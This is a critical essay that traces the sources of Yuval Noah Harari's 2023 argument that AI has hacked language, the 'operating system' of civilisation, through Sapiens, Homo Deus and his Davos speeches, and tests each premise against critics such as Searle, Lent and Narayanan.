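# The origins of Yuval Noah Harari's argument about AI and language, from Sapiens to 2023

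## The 2023 argument and the earlier ideas it rests on

In the spring of 2023 the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued, in two essays and a talk, that artificial intelligence had "hacked the operating system" of human civilisation. An operating system is the basic software that every other program on a computer depends on. Harari argued that language plays the same role in human society, so a machine that could write and speak well could gain access to everything people have built out of words, including laws, religions, money and elections. He was still making the argument in January 2026, when he told an audience at the World Economic Forum in Davos that "anything made of words will be taken over by AI", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity* (2026).

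Chatbots prompted Harari's 2023 argument, but he had set out most of its parts between 2011 and 2020, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He did so in books on the human past and future and in lectures to politicians and executives.

According to *Yuval Noah Harari*, a profile from Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, Harari is an Israeli born in 1976 who holds an Oxford doctorate, lectures in history at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem and has sold 45 million books. He wrote the first of the 2023 essays with Tristan Harris, a former Google design ethicist, and the technologist Aza Raskin. Harris and Raskin founded the Center for Humane Technology with Randima Fernando in 2018, according to the center's *About Us* page.

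### Three versions of the claim

The earliest version of the 2023 argument appeared in the New York Times on 24 March, ten days after OpenAI released GPT-4, then its most capable language model. In *You Can Have the Blue Pill or the Red Pill*, Harari, Harris and Raskin (2023) begin with a 2022 survey of more than 700 AI researchers, half of whom put the chance of human extinction or similarly lasting disempowerment from future AI at 10 per cent or more. The figure adds urgency but gives little support to the essay's argument, which is about language, because the survey covered future AI in general. The three write that most of the key skills of GPT-4 and similar tools come down to manipulating and generating language. They argue that because language is "the operating system of human culture", AI "can now hack and manipulate the operating system of civilization".

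Five weeks later, Harari had moved from saying what AI was able to do to saying what it had done. In *Yuval Noah Harari argues that AI has hacked the operating system*, published in The Economist on 28 April, he wrote that AI "has thereby hacked" the operating system. The next day, in *AI And The Future Of Humanity*, a talk at the Frontiers Forum in Montreux, Switzerland, Harari (2023) said that AI "has just hacked" it. (The video, *AI and the future of humanity* (2023), went online on 14 May.) Neither text reports an event that would explain the change, and both later return to "could" and "might". His reasons can support only this weaker wording, so it is the version worth testing.

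Harari also uses "language" broadly. In all three texts it covers words, sounds and images, and in the Times essay he counts computer code among the things that emerge from it. But nearly all his examples of institutions depend on speech and writing. A law, for instance, is a text, unlike a melody or a deepfaked photograph. He also varies the strength of his claim about language and culture. In his Economist essay, *AI has hacked the operating system of human civilization*, which the Israeli news site Ynetnews reprinted in full, he calls language the stuff of "almost all" human culture. In the talk, he says without qualification that language has always been the operating system of every culture in history.

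### The argument in five steps

Harari does not number his steps, so the order below is a reconstruction from the three texts. The first four lines are meant to support the conclusion in the fifth.

1. Institutions exist because people share stories about them.
2. People make and change those stories with language.
3. A system with enough information about people's weaknesses can steer them.
4. AI can now generate language with great skill and form intimate relationships with people.
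5. AI can therefore reshape institutions without consciousness, robots or brain implants.

Harari's stock examples for the role of stories and language (premises 1 and 2) are human rights, gods and money. He writes that human rights are not in our DNA and that people created them by telling stories and writing laws. More than 90 per cent of money is now digital information, and its value comes from what bankers, finance ministers and "cryptocurrency gurus" tell people about it. He then names three people who in his view created little real value but told stories extremely well: Sam Bankman-Fried of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, Elizabeth Holmes of the blood-testing company Theranos, and the investment manager Bernie Madoff. They are awkward examples for his argument, because courts convicted all three of fraud after money turned out to be missing and blood tests turned out not to work.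 Even an institution that rests on shared belief can depend on facts outside that belief, which limits how far any storyteller, human or machine, can sustain it.

Harari now applies the idea that a system can steer people (premise 3) to individuals rather than societies. In the talk, he imagines people having long online discussions about abortion or the war in Ukraine with a bot they take for a human. Trying to change the bot's views is a waste of time, and every exchange gives it more material for tailoring its messages to the person. His evidence that machines already steer people on a large scale is social media, where fairly primitive AI only chose which human-made posts each user saw. In the essay, Harari and colleagues argue that this was enough to polarise society, harm mental health and unravel democracy. They link to press reports on Facebook's internal documents and to a poll on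 how many Republicans doubted the 2020 election result. These sources are evidence of what Facebook's staff knew about its products and what voters believed, but Harari and colleagues do not try to answer the harder question of how much of the damage the algorithms caused.

The claim about AI's command of language (premise 4) covers both skill and intimacy. Harari said in the talk that AI was gaining a mastery of language that "surpasses the average human ability"; in his essay the day before, he had only asked what would happen once it did. The claim about skill has become much easier to accept since then. His main example for intimacy is Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer who announced in June 2022 that LaMDA, the chatbot he was working on, had become sentient. Google fired him. Harari thinks Lemoine was probably wrong about the chatbot, and finds it more interesting that he would risk a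 lucrative job for the chatbot's sake. If AI can get someone to do that, he asks, what else could it get people to do? He answers that the contest for human attention on social media is turning into a contest for intimacy, in which rival AIs try to form close relationships with people to win their votes or sell them things.

Lemoine's case shows that a person can become attached to a machine that, so far as anyone can tell, feels nothing. But it is only one case, and nobody was using LaMDA to get something from him. Harari needs to establish that a company or political party could create such attachments in millions of people and then use them to influence how those people vote, and Lemoine's case cannot establish that.

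Within days, a reader signing as MarkW raised a related doubt in the comments under Econlib's *Harari and the Danger of Artificial Intelligence*, a post by the economist Pierre Lemieux. MarkW objected that millions of people already write political content for free, so a machine that writes more of it changes little: "Attention is scarce, not text." Another reader, Dylan, replied by citing the "wrong number" text scam, in which a stranger chats for weeks to win the victim's trust before asking for money. The scam now takes a great deal of human labour, and a chatbot that remembered everything the victim had told it might do the work better. MarkW, still unpersuaded, asked how a bot would get anyone's attention in the first place. Dylan's answer seems the better one, since people do reply to such messages, but it also changes what Harari has to prove. More text alone would not do much. The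 danger lies in fluent language fitted to one person over a long time, so premise 4 is not enough without premise 3.

Harari told his audience that AI could threaten humanity without becoming conscious or learning to move about the physical world, though science fiction usually assumes it must do both first. He expected neither soon, because there was no evidence of "even a shred of consciousness" and the date at which self-driving vehicles would dominate the roads kept being pushed back. In *The Matrix*, machines have to wire themselves into human brains to control people, but prophets, poets and politicians have done it with words for thousands of years. Harari and colleagues add that if the machines needed any shooting done, they could get humans to do it "just by telling us the right story".

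The comparison with prophets is fair as far as brain implants go. But prophets and politicians also had standing, which came from an office, a reputation, or disciples who vouched for them. Harari describes only two ways for a machine to gain such standing. People grow fond of it, or they come to rely on it as an all-knowing "oracle" for news and advice.

### A scripture written by a machine

In the talk, Harari illustrated his whole argument with QAnon, an American conspiracy movement that formed around anonymous online posts known as "Q drops", which followers collected and interpreted as sacred texts. He said that, as far as anyone knows, humans wrote all of the posts and bots only helped to spread them, but future cults might revere texts written by a non-human intelligence. Religions have always claimed a non-human source for their holy books. "This was never true before", he said, but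 it could soon become true.

Such a cult would exist because its members believed the same story (premise 1), and that story would consist of texts and talk about texts (premise 2). A program with a record of each follower's fears could choose the passage most likely to keep that follower in the cult (premise 3). The same program could write the scripture and act as a patient, private confessor to every reader (premise 4). The result would be a working religious institution, perhaps with money and political influence, that did not require a conscious machine, a robot or a brain chip (the conclusion).

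Harari does not extend the example this far. He discusses fitting messages to a person a little later in the talk, when he turns to political bots. QAnon also gained its followers, whom Harari numbers in the millions, through human writing alone. It is good evidence that anonymous text can start a movement, but it does not show how much an AI author would add.

### Democracy as a conversation, and the rules Harari wants

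Harari's political conclusion depends on how he defines democracy. In the talk, he described it as an open conversation between many people about what to do, whereas in a dictatorship one person dictates. Conversations rely on language, so when AI hacks language it could destroy the conversation and democracy with it. The definition also explains his urgency, because people who can no longer hold a public conversation cannot regulate AI democratically, though an authoritarian government might still regulate it. To those who fear that slowing down would help dictatorships, he replies that unregulated AI would cause chaos, which dictatorships contain more easily than open societies do. But democracies also have elections, courts and parties, which can keep working through long periods of bad public debate, and Harari does not say how far public conversation must break down before these institutions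 fail too.

He draws two main demands from the argument. One is for safety checks before release. Harari and colleagues compare AI with medicines, which companies cannot sell untested, and ask world leaders to "buy time". A month later Harari wanted an equivalent of the Food and Drug Administration, the American agency that approves drugs, and wanted it "yesterday". In Montreux he asked governments to immediately ban the public release of further revolutionary AI tools until they were safe, but to let research continue. An open letter he signed that spring went further and called for a pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4. Mila's *Yoshua Bengio and Yuval Noah Harari discuss AI, democracy and the future* (2023) mentions his signature.

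The comparison with medicines is weak on the most important point, which is how to judge safety. A drug trial measures effects on patients against outcomes that the researchers name beforehand, but Harari does not say in any of the three texts what an AI tool would have to do, or avoid doing, to count as safe for a culture. Lemieux gave a different objection to the demand in his Econlib post. He argued that state control of AI would not protect people from the robots and might turn the robots on disobedient individuals, so it would be safer to leave AI free and widely distributed. Harari cannot easily dismiss this objection, because he spent much of 2018 warning about governments that use AI to watch and control their citizens.

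The other demand, that AI must disclose that it is AI, is missing from the Times essay but appears in both April texts as the first regulation Harari would make. If he cannot tell whether he is talking to a human or an AI, he writes, "that's the end of democracy". In Montreux, someone asked him how anyone could regulate a technology that people can train in a basement. Harari answered that the most powerful tools still required the money and computing power of a few large corporations and governments. He said global rules would be very hard to achieve in an arms race, but democratic countries could adopt the disclosure rule by themselves. He argued that the rule would not be censorship, because freedom of expression is a human right and bots are not human. By July he wanted prison terms. Fortune's *Tech execs should face 20 years in jail for letting AI bots* (2023) quotes him proposing 20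 years for anyone who fakes people, or who lets fake people onto a platform without effective countermeasures. He compared the offence to counterfeiting money, which governments have long punished severely.

Disclosure would deal with bots that pose as fellow citizens, but it would do little about Harari's other scenarios. Lemoine knew that LaMDA was a computer program and grew attached to it anyway. People who consult an AI oracle already know it is an AI. A cult that revered a non-human author might well see the label as a reason to value the text.

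### Where the premises come from

Harari had published three of the four supporting premises before 2023:

- *Sapiens* (Hebrew 2011, English 2014) supplies premises 1 and 2, on shared stories and language. In a passage that the writer Nat Eliason copies into his reading notes, Harari denies that gods, nations, money or laws exist "outside the common imagination of human beings". Other animals use communication to describe reality, he told Smithsonian Magazine before the book's American release, while "We use our communication system to create new realities."
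- *Homo Deus* (Hebrew 2015, English 2016) prepares premise 3, on steering people, with its account of dataism, Harari's name for a worldview that gives authority to data and algorithms in place of gods or human feelings.
- The Davos talk of 24 January 2018, *Will the Future Be Human?*, also belongs to premise 3. TechTalks' *AI, big data and the future of humanity* (2018) quotes its central claim: "Organisms are algorithms".
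- *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (August 2018) and an essay in The Atlantic's October 2018 issue, Harari's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), turn premise 3 into a political warning about bots that "know how to press our emotional buttons". The two are close to being one source, since getAbstract's *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* describes the essay as an excerpt from the book.
- The Davos speech of January 2020, Harari's *Read Yuval Harari's blistering warning to Davos in full* (2020), compresses premise 3 into a formula, in which biological knowledge, computing power and data multiply into the ability to "hack humans".

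Harris and Harari discussed the subject for WIRED's *How Humans Get Hacked* (2018), more than four years before they wrote for the New York Times.

Part of the conclusion is also old. Harari wrote in the Atlantic essay that a rebellion of sentient machines was unlikely in the coming decades and that manipulation by bots was more likely. Premise 4 is the new one. In the same essay, Harari does call some machine play creative, but he is referring to the chess moves of AlphaZero, a Google program that taught itself the game in four hours. He writes that bots may sell "a car, a politician, or an entire ideology", but they do so for a human elite, and he never says that they write the ideology. In the 2020 speech, too, the algorithms of Facebook, Google and Netflix choose what people will read, believe and watch, but Harari does not credit them with writing any of it.

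## Shared fictions: how language builds institutions

Premises 1 and 2, on shared stories and language, come from chapter 2 of Harari's *Sapiens* (2011). Harari wants to explain why Homo sapiens, which already lived in East Africa 150,000 years ago, did not spread across the world until about 70,000 years ago, and why every other human species died out. He credits the Cognitive Revolution, his name for the change that let people talk about things that do not physically exist.

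### From the lion warning to the guardian spirit

Green monkeys have one call for eagles and another for lions. Researchers played recordings of the calls, and the monkeys looked up when they heard the eagle call and scrambled up a tree when they heard the lion call. Harari uses the monkeys to ask what human language adds. A wider range of sounds doesn't explain the difference, since a parrot can pronounce anything Albert Einstein could. One theory is that human language is more flexible. A woman can tell her band that she saw a lion that morning near the bend in the river, following a herd of bison, and the band can then plan whether to chase off the lion and hunt the bison. Another theory is that language evolved for gossip. People need to know who in the band is honest, who cheats and who hates whom, and reliable gossip about whom to trust lets a band grow.

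Harari thinks both theories are probably right, but he gives more weight to the ability to talk about things that don't exist. Many animals can warn of a lion, but only Homo sapiens can say "The lion is the guardian spirit of our tribe." He admits that such beliefs look useless, because people who search the forest for unicorns should do worse than people who search it for mushrooms. But when many people share a belief, even strangers have a reason to trust each other.

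The prehistoric evidence for this is thin. Harari says that nobody is sure what caused the Cognitive Revolution. His earliest example of people imagining something that does not exist is an ivory figure with a human body and a lion's head, from the Stadel Cave in Germany. It is about 32,000 years old, nearly 40,000 years younger than the start of the change it is meant to illustrate. He also points to seashells found far inland at Sapiens sites, and to the lack of any sign of such trade at Neanderthal sites. The shells suggest that distant groups exchanged goods, but they cannot show what the traders believed. But Harari's 2023 argument depends only on his claim about institutions that exist now.

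### Why gossip cannot hold a large company together

According to Harari, sociological research has found that gossip can hold together a group of at most about 150 people. A company of soldiers or a family business below that size can run mostly on personal acquaintance, but larger groups need "formal ranks, titles and law books".

The arithmetic helps explain why. Each person in a group of n can pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying n by n − 1 counts every pair twice, so the group has n(n − 1)/2 pairs. A band of 50 has 1,225, the figure in *Sapiens*. Each member belongs to 49 of those pairs, but a good gossip also has to follow the other 1,176. A group of 150 is three times as large but has 11,175 pairs, about nine times as many. The carmaker Peugeot, which Harari says has about 200,000 employees, has roughly 20 billion.

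A company does not need all its employees to know one another. If every manager supervised ten people, six layers of managers would be enough for 200,000. But employees would then have to follow instructions from strangers because of their titles, and they would need a reason to accept those titles. Peugeot is too large to be held together by acquaintance, and Harari's explanation, which he introduces with a "probably", is that shared fiction holds it together instead. Two Catholics who have never met can pay for a hospital together because they believe the same things about Christ, and two lawyers who are strangers to each other can defend someone neither knows because both believe in laws, justice, human rights and the money that pays their fees.

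### How Peugeot exists

Harari uses Peugeot to show that modern institutions work in the same way. In 2008 the company made more than 1.5 million cars and earned about 55 billion euros. He asks in what sense Peugeot SA exists, and answers by imagining it without its parts. If people scrapped every Peugeot on the road, the company would go on making new ones. If a disaster killed all its employees and destroyed its assembly lines and offices, it could still borrow money, hire new staff and build new factories. It would also survive the dismissal of every manager and the sale of every share. But if a judge ordered its dissolution, Peugeot SA would vanish immediately, even though its factories would still be standing and its workers alive.

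Something similar happened in January 2021, ten years after the Hebrew edition of *Sapiens* came out. Peugeot SA merged into Fiat Chrysler, which then took the name Stellantis. Peugeot SA ceased to exist, but its factories kept making Peugeots.

Legal words had also created the company. Harari imagines Jean, a wagon-maker in thirteenth-century France, who was personally liable for everything his workshop owed. If Jean borrowed 1,000 gold coins and the business failed, he had to sell his house, his cow and his land, and perhaps even sell his children into servitude. A limited liability company removes this risk because the law treats the business as separate from its owner. After Armand Peugeot set one up in 1896, a customer whose car broke down could sue the company but not Armand, and if the company went bankrupt, he owed its creditors nothing. He died in 1915 and the company carried on.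 To create it, a lawyer had drawn up and signed a document in the form required by the French legal code, and millions of citizens then behaved as if the company existed. Harari compares the lawyer to a priest who says the right words over bread and wine at Mass.

The disaster scenario is less simple than Harari makes it look. A company cannot sign a loan agreement by itself, so a shareholder or an administrator would have to act for it, and a bank would lend only if it expected to be repaid. Peugeot SA always depended on people, though not on any particular ones. Likewise, the lawyer's document worked only because parliament had passed the law behind it and the courts would enforce that law. Someone who copied out the same words without following the procedure would not have created a company.

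### Why a shared fiction is not a lie

A green monkey was once seen giving the lion call when there was no lion, which frightened another monkey away from a banana that the caller then took. Harari counts this as a lie. He distinguishes it from an imagined reality, his other name for a shared fiction, which people sincerely believe in, often including those who promote it, and which affects the world as long as they believe in it. Harari writes that nobody was lying when the United Nations demanded in 2011 that Libya's government respect its citizens' human rights, even though the UN, Libya and human rights are all products of the imagination.

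By this standard, the three convicted fraudsters whom Harari used as examples of storytellers in 2023 belong with the monkey.

If people cooperate because they share a story, changing the story can change how they cooperate, without any change in their genes. Harari's example is France in 1789, when the population "switched almost overnight" from believing in the divine right of kings to believing in the sovereignty of the people. He also imagines a woman born in Berlin in 1900 who lived to be a hundred and whose DNA stayed the same under five political systems.

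Both examples support Harari's point about genes, but they are weaker evidence for the power of stories because so much else was changing. The French crown was close to bankruptcy in 1789, and bread was expensive. Two of the four changes of system in the Berlin woman's life followed Germany's defeat in a world war, and the Soviet army imposed one of them.

### Three kinds of reality

Later in *Sapiens*, in a passage that the website Holding Pattern paraphrases, Harari distinguishes three kinds of phenomenon:

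- **Objective** phenomena, such as radioactivity, exist whatever anyone believes.
- **Subjective** phenomena depend on the mind of one person. A child's imaginary friend disappears when the child stops believing in it.
- **Intersubjective** phenomena exist in the communication network that links many minds. They include law, money, gods and nations. If one person stops believing in them, almost nothing happens, but they can change or disappear when the beliefs of a whole society change.

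In *Homo Deus*, as quoted by Integral World, Harari writes that most people think "reality is either objective or subjective", so once they are satisfied that something is not just their own feeling, they conclude that it must be objective. This would explain why money seems objectively real, since every shop still accepts dollars even if one person privately decides they are worthless.

The definition creates a difficulty for the 2023 argument. An intersubjective thing survives the loss of any single believer, so a machine would have to change many people's minds in compatible ways to have much effect on an institution. A chatbot that tells each user something different might weaken an existing shared story, which is part of what Harari fears for democracy, but it is harder to see how it would build a new one.

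### Algorithms as owners

*Homo Deus* also contains an early link between shared fictions and AI. In *The rise of the useless class* (2017), an extract from the American edition, Harari observes that the law already treats companies and nations as "legal persons". Toyota and Argentina have no bodies or minds, but they can own land and money, sue and be sued. "We might soon grant similar status to algorithms", he writes, and an algorithm could then own a transport empire or a venture capital fund without obeying any human master. He adds that imaginary gods such as Enki and Inanna owned much of Sumer 5,000 years ago, and asks, "If gods can possess land and employ people, why not algorithms?" The passage was in print by September 2016, when UK Human Rights Blog's *No more human rights?* (2016) quoted a slightly different version, which mentions the venture capital fund but not the transport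 empire.

The comparison with gods leaves out that an algorithm could make decisions itself. People had to manage Enki's estates in his name, just as they had to sign for Peugeot. An algorithm would be the first owner of this kind that did not need people to act for it, although it would still need courts to recognise what it owned.

The route to power also differs from the one Harari described in 2023. In *Homo Deus*, lawmakers give the algorithm a place in a story that people already believe, that of the legal person, so it does not have to persuade the public of anything or write scripture.

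Harari returned to the idea at Davos in January 2026, where he asked leaders whether their countries would recognise AIs as legal persons, according to Digital Watch. By coincidence, Argentina, one of his two examples in 2016, soon took up the question. On 7 June its president, Javier Milei, announced a new legal category for non-human companies. According to Harari's *Se l'intelligenza artificiale guida le aziende* (2026), a column in Italian translation, such companies could own property, hire staff, sue people and donate to political campaigns, and human shareholders would be optional. Harari objected that they could exploit every legal loophole and would be hard to stop from breaking the law outright. In another column, reported by the Buenos Aires Times (2026), he wrote that legal personhood would give them "a master key" to financial, economic and political systems. Milei replied that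 legal recognition would make AI-run companies easier to regulate, according to the Buenos Aires Herald's *Milei, Harari clash over 'non-human companies' as Argentina pushes AI legal framework*.

Milei has a point, because a judge can dissolve a registered company, as Harari's own Peugeot example shows. But the judge has to find out what the company has done and still be able to reach its money.

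### Does the argument need the word "fiction"?

The American philosopher John Searle built a similar theory of institutions without calling them fictions. He studies institutional facts, which hold because people collectively accept them. People give an object or a person a status that its physical make-up could not provide, under rules of the form "X counts as Y in context C". For example, a piece of paper counts as money, and a ball in the opposing team's net counts as a goal. The status brings rights and duties, so a shopkeeper may have to accept a customer's banknote. In *Making the Social World* (2010), Searle goes further and claims that language creates all institutional facts through Declarations, speech acts that make something true by declaring it true. One of his main examples is the limited liability company, according to the philosopher Colin McGinn's review in The New York Review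 of Books.

Searle and Harari agree on most of the relevant points, including the example, but they differ over what to call the result. *The contract of language* (Leezenberg, 2011) explains that, for Searle, universities and presidencies are not physical objects but are "as real as stones and trees". The anthropologist C. R. Hallpike makes the same complaint about *Sapiens* more sharply. In a passage that New Politics quotes, he says that Harari confuses "what is material with what is real". Laws are not material, but they are real in a way that Santa Claus is not.

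Harari has a partial reply in *Sapiens*, where he says that laws, money and nations "exist in a different way" from radioactivity. That is close to Searle's view. But he also says that they do not exist outside the stories people tell, and in *Homo Deus* he offers a test of whether something is real: "Can it suffer?" A bank fails the test, but so does a river, as New Politics points out, and Harari counts rivers as objectively real. The test makes more sense as a rule about whose interests matter morally. Harari seems to use it that way when he tells Smithsonian magazine that only individuals suffer, never corporations or nations.

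Harari's 2023 argument works just as well without the word "fiction". It assumes that institutions depend on what people collectively accept and that language shapes what they accept. Searle's theory supports both assumptions, but Harari can make a weaker claim about language than Searle does. McGinn objects that a species that could not speak might create money or marriage through shared thoughts alone. Even if that is true, Harari needs to show only that humans in fact use words to run their institutions.

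Dropping the word would also help Harari politically. Collins (2023) argues in *A Critique of Yuval Noah Harari's Sapiens* that the book's philosophical positions undercut Harari's later work as a public intellectual. It is awkward to ask people to defend democracy and human rights from AI after telling them both are made up. Calling them institutional facts avoids suggesting that they are illusions, though it does not prove that they are worth defending.

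The argument would no longer give the impression that institutions are flimsy and that a good enough storyteller could rewrite them. Searle's account helps explain why rewriting them is hard. A Declaration normally works only when the speaker has the right standing. A passer-by cannot marry a couple by pronouncing them married, however eloquent the speech. Searle does discuss an exception, the American Declaration of Independence of 1776. Its signers had no authority to create a country and acted as if they did, but they also had to win a war.

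### Production, force and interest

The war points to a broader objection, that institutions depend on more than stories. The New Atlantis' *A Reductionist History of Humankind* contrasts Harari with Jared Diamond, whose *Guns, Germs, and Steel* explains history through climate, disease and technology. In Harari's version, the reviewer writes, history is "the gradual triumph of mind over matter". McGinn adds that people can only give a status to something suitable. They could not use electrons or stars as money, because money has to be portable and easy to exchange. Likewise, Peugeot's legal personality would not have kept it in business for long if it had stopped producing cars that people would buy.

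Force is a harder problem for Harari, because people often obey institutions they do not believe in. Leezenberg criticises Searle for treating an employee who hears "You're fired!" as a party to an agreement, when the employee may be in no position to resist. Searle concedes that many people in Nazi Germany went along with the regime out of prudence or apathy. This criticism is a bigger problem for Harari than for Searle, because Searle requires only acceptance, while *Sapiens* describes an imagined reality as something everyone believes in. If fear or habit keeps people obedient, an AI could change what they privately think without changing what they do.

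Harari has replies on both interest and force. He argues in chapter 2 of *Sapiens* that even trade, which looks like the plainest case of material interest, "cannot exist without trust", and that strangers create trust by appealing to a common god or ancestor, or today to the dollar and the Federal Reserve. He still held this view in December 2024, when he called money "the most successful story ever told" in the IMF's *Humankind's Comparative Advantage*. Later in *Sapiens*, he argues that nobody can run an army by coercion alone, because at least some of its soldiers and commanders have to believe in something. These replies show that interest and force usually need some shared belief, but not that belief could sustain institutions without interest or force, as it would have to if a machine supplied only the stories.

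The writer Jeremy Lent (2018), in *Yuval Harari*, instead accuses Harari of relying on fictions of his own. Lent lists four: that nature is a machine, that liberalism has no ready alternative, that life is meaningless and it is best to do nothing, and that humanity's future is a spectator sport. On the last, Lent quotes Harari's defence that he is offering "a historical prediction, not a political manifesto", and replies that someone with millions of readers affects the future he predicts.

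Lent, however, uses "fiction" in a different sense. Money works because people believe in it, but believing that organisms are machines does not make them machines. If Harari is wrong about organisms, he has made an ordinary mistake. It would seriously weaken premise 3, which relies on the idea that organisms are algorithms, but not his account of money or companies.

### Telling a story and getting people to believe it

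Another of Lent's remarks bears more directly on AI. He says that many new political visions already exist, but that the corporations that dominate the mass media choose not to give them a platform. If that is even partly true, a shortage of stories is not what keeps institutions from changing.

Harari had made a similar point in *Sapiens*, straight after the Peugeot example. He writes that the difficulty lies "in convincing everyone else to believe" a story rather than in telling it, and that much of history is about how people have managed this. His examples suggest part of the answer, since the priest at Mass had the authority of the Church, and Armand Peugeot's lawyer had a certificate and the French legal code.

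A language model can draft a company's founding documents, a constitution or a gospel in seconds. But a registry has to accept the documents before the company exists, and a gospel becomes scripture only if people revere it. Fluent text alone therefore does not give a machine power over institutions. Harari also needs to explain how the machine would make people believe what it writes, and he looked for an explanation in his work on data and algorithms.

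## Hackable humans: from dataism to the formula of 2020

Harari argues from biology that if a person is a kind of data processor, a machine with enough information should be able to work out what that person will believe and do. He set out this view in *Homo Deus*, and by 2020 he had turned it into a claim that companies and governments would soon be able to hack human beings.

### God, feelings, data

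An algorithm is a set of steps for solving a problem or reaching a decision. In *Homo Deus*, Harari applies the word to animals as well as computers. His example is a baboon that spots bananas near a lion and has to weigh its hunger against the danger. It does this with feelings instead of numbers. Natural selection shaped those feelings, because baboons that misjudged lions left fewer offspring. "Organisms are algorithms", Harari concludes in a passage that the blog An Anthology of Thought & Emotion (2017) reproduces. He sees no reason to think organic algorithms can do anything that non-organic ones could never copy or surpass.

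Harari drew the political consequence in a 2016 Financial Times essay. He wrote that humanists were wrong to think that feelings express free will, but that trusting feelings still "made very good practical sense" (quoted in the blog post *On Dataism*), because nobody else could hope to understand a person's feelings better than that person did. If a machine can, this reason for trusting feelings disappears.

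Harari fits the change into a history of authority. Medieval Europeans looked to God for authority, through the Bible and the priest. Humanism moved authority to human feelings, so the voter chooses the government, the customer is always right, and two men in love do no wrong if nobody is hurt. Harari says authority is now moving to data. Briggs, in *The New Religion Of Dataism (Another Version Of Man-As-God)*, quotes Harari's example of choosing a partner. Priests and parents once decided, then people followed their feelings, and a dataist will ask Google, which has read all their emails and has second-by-second graphs of their heart rate on every date. Briggs calls this "obvious silliness".

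Dataism is the worldview that approves of this last move. Harari did not invent the word. In *The Dangerous Populist Science of Yuval Noah Harari* (Current Affairs, 2022), the neuroscientist Darshana Narayanan credits it to the journalist David Brooks and complains that *Homo Deus* acknowledges neither Brooks nor Steve Lohr, who published a book called *Data-ism* in 2015.

Harari does not always make clear whether he is describing dataism or defending it. In *Homo Deus*, he presents it as other people's belief and ends the book by asking whether organisms really are just algorithms. But he also writes that dataism has "already conquered most of the scientific establishment". Narayanan found that the footnote for this claim cites four books, three of them by non-scientists. At Davos in January 2018, Harari endorsed the idea that organisms are algorithms outright, calling it "the big insight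 of modern life sciences", as TechTalks reports.

### The Kindle that reads its reader

Harari explained how data might acquire this authority in a talk of February 2017, which Carnegie Council's *Homo Deus* (2017) transcribes. He asked how people choose a book. A medieval priest would have recommended the Bible, and a humanist would have sent them to a bookshop to follow their instincts. Amazon recommends books by comparing a customer with millions of others, which Harari called "just the first baby step". He then described three further stages, using Amazon's e-reader, the Kindle:

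1. The Kindle records which pages a person reads quickly or slowly, and where the person stops. Harari said that it already did this, but that it was still very primitive.
2. Face-recognition software tells the Kindle when the reader laughs, cries or gets bored. He considered this technically feasible in 2017.
3. Sensors on or inside the body track blood pressure, heart rate, sugar level and brain activity, so Amazon learns the emotional effect of every sentence. He thought this would probably be possible in five to ten years.

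A reader who finishes *War and Peace* soon forgets most of it, but Amazon would remember everything and know "how to press your emotional buttons". It could then recommend what to study, whom to date or whom to vote for.

Each stage gives Amazon more data, but somebody still has to interpret it. A reader may slow down on a page because it is beautiful or confusing, or because a child has walked in. A camera would record the child, but a pulse sensor would show excitement during a battle scene without showing whether the reader was thrilled or upset. Even a perfect record would cover only reactions to Tolstoy, and Harari gives no evidence that Amazon could use those reactions to work out how to change a vote.

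### What "hack" came to mean

Harari also uses the phrase "hack humans" in the talk, eleven months before his better-known speech at Davos. It appears in only one sentence, near the beginning, about learning to engineer and manufacture bodies, brains and minds, and he does not apply it to the Kindle.

At Davos in 2018, Harari said that hacking humans came before engineering them. He said an algorithm that understood him better than he understood himself could predict his desires, manipulate his emotions and even make decisions for him. That August, he wrote in the introduction to *21 Lessons for the 21st Century* (Harari, 2018) that scientists, corporations and governments were "learning to hack the human brain", and that the crisis of liberal democracy was happening in neurons and synapses as well as in parliaments. In the same book, he credits *Homo Deus* with the longer discussion of how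 information technology and biotechnology were merging.

Harari finally defined "hack" in his conversation with Tristan Harris, which WIRED released on 4 October 2018. To hack a human being, he said, is to understand what is happening in the body, brain and mind well enough to predict what the person will do. He added that whoever can do this can "usually also manipulate and control and even replace" the person, according to *When Tech Knows You Better Than You Know Yourself*, the transcript by the interviewer, Nicholas Thompson. Six months later, at Stanford, Harari dropped the word "usually" and spoke of an algorithm that understands him better than he does and "can therefore manipulate me, enhance me, or replace me", according to Thompson's transcript, *Will AI Enhance or Hack Humanity?*. The change matters because understanding someone does not automatically give you the power to change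 what they do.

### The formula and its factors

The Stanford conversation, which the McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society's *Yuval Noah Harari in Conversation with Fei-Fei Li, Moderated by Nicholas Thompson* (2019) dates to 22 April, also contains the formula that Harari made famous at Davos nine months later. At Stanford he gave it as "B times C times D equals HH". For Davos Harari added an A, for "ability", which turned the result into a cry of alarm:

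B × C × D = AHH

B is biological knowledge, which is needed to interpret signals from the body and brain. C is computing power, which finds patterns in the records of millions of people. D is data about the person and about others for comparison. Harari says that the Gestapo and the KGB could not hack whole populations because nobody had enough biological knowledge or computing power.

Because the factors multiply, the result is zero if any one of them is zero. A government with vast computing power and biological knowledge could not hack a person it had no data about. Harari told the Stanford audience that data is the easiest of the three to regulate, since nobody will stop research in biology or computer science. But under the formula a partial limit would be weak, because if a law halved the available data, a single doubling of computing power would cancel the effect.

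The formula works as an easily remembered list of ingredients, but it cannot support such calculations, because Harari has not given any of the factors a unit and nobody has measured them or their product. In another session at Davos, he said that a hacker needs "enough computer power, and enough data", according to the World Economic Forum's *'The US should be proud of Huawei,' hackable humans* (2020). "Enough" suggests a set of minimum requirements, whereas in a product more data can make up for less biology. The formula also has no term for how well people know themselves, although Harari's test is whether a machine knows them better than they do.

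### Predicting, manipulating and deciding

In the Davos speech, Harari says that a hacker could use this ability to predict people's feelings and decisions, manipulate them, and eventually make decisions for people. His favourite example, from his own life, illustrates the first two. He realised at 21 that he was gay. He told WIRED that an algorithm could have worked it out when he was 14 by tracking his eyes as a man and a woman in swimsuits appeared on television. If Coca-Cola had known and shown him an advertisement with a shirtless man, while Pepsi showed him a woman in a bikini, he would have bought Coke and believed he had chosen it freely.

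Eye tracking might well have revealed Harari's orientation, although when he said that even a very stupid AI would not miss it, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, his partner in the Stanford conversation, answered "I'm not so sure!" Harari says that "naturally enough" he buys Coke, but a company can know whom a man finds attractive and still fail to sell him a drink. The story also depends on Pepsi being passive. If both companies had the algorithm, their efforts might partly cancel out.

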